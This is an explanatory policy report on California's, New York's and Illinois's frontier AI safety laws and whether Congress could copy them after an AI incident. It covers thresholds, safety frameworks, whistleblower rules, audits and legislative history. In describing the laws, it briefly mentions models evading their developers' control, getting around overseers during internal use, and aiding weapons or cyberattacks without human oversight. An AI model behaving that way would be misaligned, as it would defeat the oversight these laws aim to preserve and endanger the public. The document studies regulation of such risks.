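# California's and New York's frontier AI safety laws as templates for federal legislation after an AI incident

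## What the California and New York laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the safety of frontier models, which are AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, issue a report with each new model, and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on the agreed condition that the legislature would soon amend it. She signed that change, known in New York as a chapter amendment, on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect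 on January 1, 2027.

Congress has passed no comparable law, but if an AI incident pushed it to act, it might be able to use text that states have already passed. Newsom offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, though not for Congress, in a signing statement summarized in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois has since repeated most of the California wording in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law on July 6, 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) treats the California, New York and Illinois laws as an apparently deliberate set. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds an emerging consensus on their central idea, the published safety framework.

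None of these states sets a technical standard for models. Companies have most of the expertise, so they choose their own safety practices and must disclose them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the purpose of this approach as producing evidence about AI risks that later laws can use. John Bailey compares the three statutes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He regards mandatory transparency as the right place to start because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology.

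### Preemption, floors, ceilings and moratoriums

Any federal version would have to settle what happens to the state laws it was based on. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It can be express, when Congress writes into a statute which state laws it overrides, or implied, when a court finds that a state law conflicts with a federal one or that Congress meant to occupy the whole field. Congress can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which bars them from imposing stricter requirements on the same matter. If Congress enacted the developers' duties in SB 53 unchanged as a floor, Illinois could still require outside audits, which California does not, whereas a ceiling on the same subject would prevent Illinois from requiring them.

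A moratorium bars state AI laws for a fixed period, with or without a federal rule in their place. The House passed one in May 2025 as part of H.R. 1, the budget bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have stopped enforcement by cities and counties as well as by states (Frazier and Thierer 2025, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*). The Institute for Law & AI reads the House version as covering virtually any law on AI, and reports that negotiators cut its length from ten years to five and added exceptions, including one for generally applicable laws. The Senate defeated the measure in July. In the Carnegie Endowment's view (2025), who should govern AI had by then gone from an abstract question to a central one in practical policymaking.

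Unlike that moratorium, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 includes a federal safety rule. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

State lawmakers prepared for federal action. California's *SB 53* (2025) does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. California, New York and Illinois also let a developer meet certain state duties by complying with an equivalent or stricter federal rule that a state agency has designated. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a law firm alert, suggests that these clauses make courts less likely to find the state laws impliedly preempted. The option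 covers only incident reporting in California and New York. It covers more duties in Illinois, but there the federal rule must itself require independent audits, so a federal copy of SB 53 would not qualify.

Two of the states preempt local regulation of frontier AI. California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted on or after January 1, 2025, that govern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois reserves all regulation of frontier models to the state.

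### Who the laws cover

Coverage depends on computing power and revenue. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins to train a frontier model, so it can have duties before it has a product to sell. The computing threshold is 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer later applies to an earlier model. A developer can therefore cross the threshold by continuing to train a model that began below it.

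The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. California's threshold counts all revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI, so a small laboratory inside a big conglomerate counts as large. An independent startup with few sales avoids the heavier duties even if it has billions in investment.

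Frontier developers below the revenue line must publish a basic transparency report with each new model, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents (within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois). California and Illinois also require them to follow the whistleblower rules. None of the three states requires them to have a safety framework.

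The computing threshold in the state laws comes from a 2023 Biden administration executive order. No model on the market had reached it then, and xAI's Grok 3 became the first to pass it in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), which gives this history, argues that the threshold has no strong technical basis and will increasingly cover models that pose no catastrophic risk. The threshold can also miss dangerous models, because distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, passes on much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computing. New York's original bill covered distilled models and set a $100 million floor on the cost of computing. The March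 2026 amendment removed both provisions and adopted California's language.

The revenue test partly addresses the complaint about breadth, because a small company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has only the short list of duties. It doesn't address distilled models. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can change the definitions.

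New York's law has two limits that SB 53 lacks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the chapter amendment, applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. It also exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities, along with the Empire AI consortium, a research computing project.

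### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk is almost word for word the same in all three statutes, and most of the other duties depend on it. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's storage, use or release, will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of the harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

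- give "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Some risks are excluded even when the potential harm is large enough to qualify. Information that a model gives out does not count if the public could find it in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models to which frontier models belong). Lawful activity of the federal government does not count. Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute to it. A separate provision excludes losses in the value of equity, so a fall in share prices after an AI failure could not by itself meet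 the $1 billion threshold.

These conditions exclude some serious harms. If criminals used a model in thousands of unrelated frauds totaling $2 billion, no single incident would reach the threshold. If a human team closely directed a model through a cyberattack on a hospital network, the attack would have had meaningful human oversight, so it would count only if the model had also evaded someone's control. A model that helped a novice build a biological weapon would most clearly meet the definition, but a developer could still argue that the same instructions were already public.

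The definition does not cover discrimination, surveillance or misuse of personal data. States address these in other statutes, which mostly regulate how people use AI systems rather than how companies build them.

### The safety framework

Under SB 53, the main duty of a large frontier developer is to write a safety framework covering ten topics, post it prominently on its website and follow it. The framework must cover the capability thresholds at which the company would conclude that a model could cause a catastrophe, the mitigations it applies in response, and its review of both before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. It must also address the dangers of that in-house use, including the possibility that a model gets around its overseers. Other required topics are the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers produced by training, which are in effect the model),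 the response to critical safety incidents, and the criteria for updating the framework. The remaining topics are the use of national and international standards, assessment by third parties, and internal governance.

For each topic, the developer must describe how it "approaches" the matter. It must therefore have a policy and disclose it, but the California Legislature left the policy's content to the developer. For example, a framework must explain the developer's approach to outside assessment, but the text does not require the developer to commission any. The developer also sets its own capability thresholds.

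New York kept California's ten topics but changed the verb to "handles" and added "in detail," so a large frontier developer must describe in detail how it handles each one. The addition may matter, because a vague framework that passes in California could fall short in New York. How much detail is enough will remain unclear until a regulator or a court decides.

A developer can change its framework whenever it likes. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material modification, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. No agency approves the framework or any changes to it in advance. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, but, at least on the face of the text, it can avoid a violation by first weakening the framework and publishing the new version and its reasons on time. The check on weakening is publicity, since competitors,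 journalists, employees and legislators can compare the old version with the new one.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

### Transparency reports and internal use

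The framework covers a company's practices in general, while a transparency report covers one model. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish the report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic contents are undemanding:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it;
- the release date, the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces;
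- the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

A large frontier developer must add to the report summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments for the model, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to satisfy its framework. It can put these in a system card or model card, the technical document that leading developers already issue with a new model. For those companies, the law mostly makes an existing practice mandatory. California's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

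The laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own staff therefore does not have to publish a transparency report on it. But a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer specifies the alternative schedule and informs the Office of Emergency Services, while in New York and Illinois the agency has to agree to it. The public does not see these summaries, because all three states exempt them from their public records laws.

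Companies update their models constantly, so it also matters when a modified model counts as "substantially modified." The statutes leave that decision to the developer, whose framework must explain how it decides.

### False statements and whistleblowers

All three states prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, because disclosure is of little use if companies can mislead. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The ban also covers statements outside the required documents, so it could in principle apply to an executive's interview or a marketing page.

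Outsiders often won't be able to tell whether a statement is false, so California relies on employees. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees for disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, or using contracts to prevent those disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a violation of the act or a catastrophic risk that endangers public health or safety in a specific and substantial way. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. They must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with those whom a report accuses.

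If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal or other reprisal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Employees who win can recover attorney's fees. The whistleblower chapter is also broader than the rest of SB 53 because it covers dangers from any foundation model that a frontier developer builds, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But it protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves intact.

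New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists as a change from earlier drafts. Illinois followed California in including whistleblower protections. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists stronger internal reporting duties among the Illinois act's distinctive features, but the act's internal channel is nearly identical to California's, so the contrast on this point is with New York. Illinois left out SB 53's rule on the burden of proof and instead extended its general Whistleblower Act to cover disclosures about violations of the AI law.

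### Registration, rulemaking and penalties

New York gave an agency more continuing authority than California did. The New York State Senate text creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its significant owners and its contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership or other material facts change. Large frontier developers share the office's operating costs. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

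The office can also write rules, including new reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would serve safety and transparency. SB 53 gives no California agency a general power of that kind, so adding to California's duties would mostly require another vote of the legislature. This may be the most important difference between the two laws for anyone who wants to copy one of them.

Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York. Both laws penalize the same failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited false statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with the developer's own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and New York's act expressly creates no right for private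 parties to sue.

The fines in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must publish a transparency report, but the penalty sections do not cover a company of that size. In California, its employees could still sue over retaliation.

### Illinois and its outside audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's law, but its largest obligations start later. It requires a safety framework from January 1, 2028. Large frontier developers must also hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting on that date or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the first such mandate in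 any state. New York's legislature had passed a similar mandate in its original bill, but it was dropped in negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Under the act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may impose security conditions, such as restricting note-taking or requiring the auditor to read material on the developer's premises.

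The auditor then writes a signed report covering whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, the state of the developer's internal controls, and the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

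The auditor examines compliance with the act's section on frameworks and disclosures, including the company's duty to follow its own framework. The statute does not direct the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate, so a company that sets lax thresholds and follows them should pass. This kind of audit therefore addresses one weakness of the California model, that nobody outside the company can see whether it keeps its promises, but the company remains free to decide what to promise.

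California has since begun to develop a supply of outside auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, lawmakers there enacted two measures in 2026. SB 813 starts a process for setting standards for independent verification organizations, which would check developers' safety work. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from practicing. As the coalition describes them, neither measure requires developers to hire an auditor.

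Illinois's law also differs in smaller ways. It requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable. Its registration scheme resembles New York's, but requires renewal every year instead of every two years.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
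| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Ten topics | Same ten, "in detail" | Same ten as California |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration and fees | No | Yes, renewal every two years | Yes, renewal every year |
| General rulemaking power | No | Yes | No |
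| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### A worked case

A hypothetical company had $600 million in revenue in 2026, began training its first frontier model in California that autumn, and plans to release it in all three states on March 1, 2027.

The company becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2027, because its revenue in the preceding calendar year exceeded $500 million. SB 53 has no grace period for newcomers, so the company's safety framework should be on its website from that day, two months before the release. New York requires the same document to cover ten topics "in detail", and that requirement applies no later than when the model becomes available there. By then the company must also have filed its disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, and it will owe both states a share of their administrative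 costs.

By March 1, the company must publish the transparency report, with the basic facts and summaries of its risk assessments. A system card meets this requirement in all three states, provided the summaries are machine-readable for Illinois. In 2027, Illinois will require summaries of assessments made under the company's framework, but it will not require the framework itself until 2028. This gap will not affect a company that already has a framework for California.

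After the release, the company sends the three state agencies its confidential summaries on internal use, every three months by default. If it raises a capability threshold on April 10 and the change is material, it must publish the revised framework and its reasons by May 10. In 2028 it must hire an auditor to comply with Illinois law. If the auditor delivers the report on September 1 that year, the company must post the summary and the redacted copy online by October 1.

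If the company had released the model in December 2026, and its 2025 revenue had also been above the threshold, only California's law would have been in force on the release date. If its 2026 revenue had been $400 million instead of $600 million, it would have to publish only the basic report on March 1, and neither state could fine it under these laws for failing to do so.

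## The case for copying the state laws into federal law

The case for copying the state laws is mainly that it would save time. After an alarming AI incident, members of Congress would be under pressure to pass something quickly. If they drafted a new bill, they would have to decide before the pressure faded which companies to cover, what counts as a catastrophe and which events companies must report. The California and New York laws already contain answers to these questions. Opponents have had a chance to challenge those answers, the leading companies already do much of what the laws require, and three states have enacted nearly the same wording.

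Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta make the fullest version of this argument in their CSIS report. They compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the commitments that 20 AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a 2025 proposal from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Under all nine, the developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least part of it, assesses the risks of its models and takes steps to reduce them. Caroli and Mehta conclude that Congress could build on this common core instead of inventing its own, and that doing so could in theory bring a national law sooner. State legislatures also tried heavier rules, which failed, so Congress can see which provisions are likely to defeat a bill. Caroli and Mehta caution, however, that the states and the EU still disagree about definitions and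 scope, and that such disagreements have often blocked legislation.

Some skeptics of AI regulation accept the same core requirements. Bailey would start with mandatory transparency. *The high price of regulating AI*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, opposes a new AI agency and supports preempting state laws, but would require the few companies that train the largest models to publish safety protocols, report critical incidents promptly and protect whistleblowers. The Carnegie Endowment also calls transparency rules an obvious place for Congress to start, though it thinks state experiments may still be valuable in the near term.

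There is good evidence that companies already comply. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the framework the law requires and wrote that much of it had evolved from practices the company had followed since 2023. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote SB 53, says the bill codifies voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. A federal version would therefore cost these companies little. Anthropic argues that a legal duty is still useful because it stops companies from quietly dropping their commitments as models become more capable or competition intensifies.

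Supporters can also point to a case in which the government acted without a suitable law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. A July commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that officials were apparently caught by surprise, used powers not designed for frontier AI, and gave the company no due process. It calls for legislation as soon as possible, whether or not the decision was justified, but opposes the bipartisan House draft as written because of its preemption clause.

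Governor Newsom has given the idea qualified support. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, offered a "blueprint" for AI policy beyond California's borders and described the state as "pressing the federal government to act on national standards." He asked California's legislature to align the state's rules with any federal standards that maintain or exceed SB 53's protections, so a weaker federal copy would not meet his condition. He did not ask Congress to enact SB 53's text. The same day's press release from the Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), was less qualified and called the law "a model for the nation to follow."

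### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying that such rules would be better made at the federal level but that AI would keep advancing before Washington acted. It also said that the bill's computing threshold might miss some powerful models, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. That December, it asked Congress for a transparency law based on the same practices and limited to the largest developers.

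By June 2026 it wanted more than that. Anthropic (2026), in a proposal called the Advanced AI Framework, kept SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, its 15-day reporting deadline and most of its definition of a critical safety incident. It changed other parts of the California text:

- The computing threshold falls to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state figure.
- The revenue test counts only revenue from AI, and a company also qualifies if it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.
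- The theft of a model's weights is reportable even if nobody is hurt, whereas SB 53 requires a death or injury.

Anthropic would also require independent evaluation within six months of enactment, and it set out several ways for government to block or deter dangerous releases. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the change is needed because AI is progressing so quickly that transparency alone is no longer enough.

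OpenAI proposes that Congress adopt a common legal framework that states develop first, an approach it calls "reverse federalism." Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois requirements as the foundation for federal legislation, "not its endpoint." The proposal would add yearly outside audits and, once CAISI has the staff and expertise, a mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release. Congress would then preempt state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI published the proposal in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

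OpenAI has also used the convergence of the three states' laws to argue against further state rules. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote that states could create "a de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirror one another, and warned them against "policy creep" beyond the shared elements. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that companies across the industry similarly want one federal transparency rule in place of several state ones. Companies thus support a federal law partly to end the state laws, although Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal.

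Both companies would start from the state texts, and both now propose to go further. The House draft takes a similar approach. Its frontier provisions "closely track" the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, doubts it was a coincidence that the draft appeared so soon after the Illinois legislature passed its bill.

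### SB 1047 and the veto

The claim that opponents have already tested these texts depends on their history, which begins with Wiener's SB 1047. The California legislature passed that bill in August 2024, but it did not become law. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

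Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, the ability to shut the whole system down and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, and it could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have written regulations and auditing standards. Companies that rent out computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30 percent for a repeat offense.

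Parts of the bill went beyond anything European legislators had considered. Experts told Caroli and Mehta that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time.

Opposition to the vetoed bill was broad. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) described staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator led some of it, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" because it feared that precise testing requirements would be too rigid and soon go out of date. The Hill reported that several prominent California Democrats in Congress also voiced concerns, and that SB 53 was generally better received. The lawmakers' concerns matter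 more than most for a federal version because members of Congress would vote on it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) supported regulation, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and that "Safety protocols must be adopted." He objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, and for lacking an empirical basis.

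### How SB 53 changed before it passed

After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, favored transparency, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and independent evaluation. It cautioned against using a developer's size to decide whom to regulate, since small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. It added that a size test could catch big companies in other industries that were only exploring AI.

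Wiener's new bill followed much of this advice. In July 2025 the legislature added a requirement for outside audits, which would have started in 2030. Then, on September 5, it cut the bill back. The committee's staff wrote that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns", and listed them:

- the audit requirement disappeared;
- the revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million;
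- the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million;
- contractors lost their whistleblower protection, which left outside testers and auditors without it;
- the attorney general lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, and the Department of Technology gained a duty to make recommendations instead;
- some kinds of critical safety incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm;
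- risk assessments of models in internal use went to the state as confidential summaries instead of to the public.

The staff analysis doesn't link each cut to a particular objector. AI News, a newsletter, attributes the removal of the audits to technology firms, which had called them overly burdensome. The staff analysis also quotes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, which is the best record of what industry wanted. The groups welcomed the September amendments but still opposed the bill unless the legislature changed it further. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and for a clear statement that a developer is not responsible for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified. They objected to a separate whistleblower law for one industry, to the quarterly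 summaries on internal use, and to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. They also quoted the experts' report to argue against the bill's focus on large developers.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters, which also included labor unions, the University of California and many AI safety groups. The registered opponents were mostly trade associations and included no frontier developers. But Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest companies put "millions" into a late campaign against the bill.

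This history weakens the idea that the fight with opponents is over. The trade groups still had a written list of demands when the bill passed, and they could present the same list to Congress. The bargaining also did little to address Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53, which he signed, kept the earlier bill's computing threshold and added a revenue test of the kind his own experts had advised against. Apart from the yearly recommendations on definitions, the main difference between the two bills was how much each required of developers. One such difference, which Kumayama, Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden point out in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, is that SB 53 creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause.

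### How New York's bill came to match California's

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, three months before California finished SB 53, and the New York bill was stricter in several ways. Justine Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* covers the bill as it stood before Governor Hochul acted. It prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Developers had to implement safeguards, keep records of their tests and name senior staff responsible for compliance. They also had to report certain events that increased the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of model weights, even if no harm had followed. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts SB 1047 would have set for a $100 million model.

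The bill had lost some of its stronger parts even before that vote. An earlier version protected employees and contractors who reported dangers, but Gluck lists whistleblower protection among the duties that only California imposed. Caroli and Mehta report that a requirement for outside evaluation met "fierce opposition" and was missing from the text Hochul signed.

The chapter amendment then replaced much of what was left with California's wording. It removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", meaning that California's law set the pattern for another state. Caroli and Mehta suggest a "lock-in effect", in which the other bills moved quickly toward the milder SB 53 once it existed.

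The amendment weakened some parts of the act but strengthened others. It lowered the casualty threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, added a model's escape from human control to the listed dangers, and created the new office with power to write rules. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

| Provision | Where it appeared | What happened to it | Objections on record |
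|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | SB 1047; RAISE as passed in June 2025 | Absent from SB 53; removed from RAISE by the amendment | Probably industry, in CSIS's judgment |
| Ability to shut a model down fully | SB 1047 | Absent from the later bills | One of SB 1047's most disputed provisions |
| Outside audits or evaluation | SB 1047; SB 53 from July to September 2025; early RAISE | Removed from both; Illinois enacted audits in 2026 | Technology firms in California; "fierce opposition" in New York |
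| Larger penalties | SB 1047; SB 53 until September 2025; RAISE as passed | $1 million in California; $1 million, then $3 million in New York | California trade groups, which still found $1 million excessive |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | SB 1047; SB 53 until September 2025; early RAISE | Removed from both | California trade groups opposed the whole whistleblower section |
| State power to change who is covered | SB 1047's board; SB 53's attorney general | Yearly recommendations to California's legislature | Unnamed "opposition concerns" |

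The similarity of the three state laws is good evidence that SB 53's wording can pass a legislature, at least in states that Democrats control. It is much weaker evidence that the wording reduces risk, because the three legislatures did not arrive at it independently. New York amended its act to match California's, and Illinois repeated most of the same text. Caroli and Mehta themselves explain the wider convergence by noting that the same companies, academics and advocacy groups took part in drafting the state bills and the European code.

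### What kind of vetting the texts have had

"Vetted" can mean several things, and the state laws have been through some of them much more thoroughly than others.

The state laws went through a great deal of legislative bargaining, but the final California text received less scrutiny than the two-year history suggests. The Senate's 37–0 vote and the committee's earlier 10–0 vote were on previous versions. The committee considered the September 5 text on September 11, and its staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

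The legal drafting is fairly mature. Successive versions merged overlapping definitions and added exclusions for publicly available information and for falls in share prices. New York legislators also dropped a clause on distilled models. Caroli and Mehta point out that the clause would have missed a small, dangerous model made by some other technique, and they think legislators probably dropped it for that reason. Congress would still have to choose a federal agency to receive the reports, decide who could sue, fit the whistleblower rules into federal employment law and say what happens to state law. It would also have to answer the trade groups' question about models that other companies modify.

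Technical review has been partial. The experts' report dealt with principles and came out before the legislature wrote the September text. In the governor's press release, the report's three leaders said that SB 53 "moves us towards" their recommendations, but the law lacks the independent evaluation they had emphasized. Nobody in this process tested whether publishing a safety framework makes a catastrophe less likely, and it is hard to see how they could have done so in advance.

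Courts have had little opportunity to examine the laws, since only California's is in force and only the state's attorney general can sue for its civil penalties. A federal law would avoid one constitutional objection. Two Andreessen Horowitz executives argued in 2025 that many state AI bills risk violating the Commerce Clause, which limits states' power to burden interstate trade but gives Congress the power to regulate it. Free speech objections, for example to compulsory publication, would still apply to a federal copy.

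Only California's law has been used in practice, starting in January 2026, less than a year ago. That is long enough to show whether companies can produce the required documents, but too short to show much about what happens when a company breaks its own framework and contests the penalty.

The texts of the two laws are well tested as political compromises and reasonably well tested as drafting, but hardly tested as safety measures.

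### Bargaining in calm times

Critics can argue that the main selling point of the state laws, that they were negotiated before any disaster, is also a weakness. Such bargaining shows what industry will accept, which may be quite different from what works. Most of the cuts to SB 53 favored developers, and the committee's staff said openly that the cuts responded to the opposition. Even Caroli and Mehta, who want Congress to use the state laws, describe the most widely accepted measures as the "minimum common denominator" among the parties. An incident would also change the politics, so provisions that failed in 2025 might pass in the month after a catastrophe. If Congress spent that month enacting the 2025 compromise, it might not return to the subject for years.

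Supporters reasonably reply that a modest law in force is better than a strong bill that stalls, and that industry acceptance helps when time is short. Disclosure would also give Congress evidence for stricter rules later. What industry accepts can change quickly. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which included outside audits, but less than two years later proposed yearly audits and mandatory federal testing. Illinois enacted an audit requirement within a year of California dropping one.

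This reply is a persuasive argument for starting from the state laws, but it doesn't show that Congress should copy the final texts unchanged. The legislative record also contains sections that lawmakers removed, already drafted in statutory language. After an incident, Congress could take SB 53's definitions and reporting structure, add Illinois's audit section, and consider New York's original ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The Illinois section has made it past both a legislature and a governor. The New York ban passed both houses but never took effect, so Congress would have to do more of its own work to define "unreasonable" and determine who decides.

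## The case that the state laws are too weak for a federal standard

An AI incident might give Congress only one real chance to legislate, and critics of copying the state laws don't want Congress to use it on disclosure rules. A company can obey a disclosure law by accurately describing poor precautions, so these critics want a federal law that also requires the precautions to be good enough.

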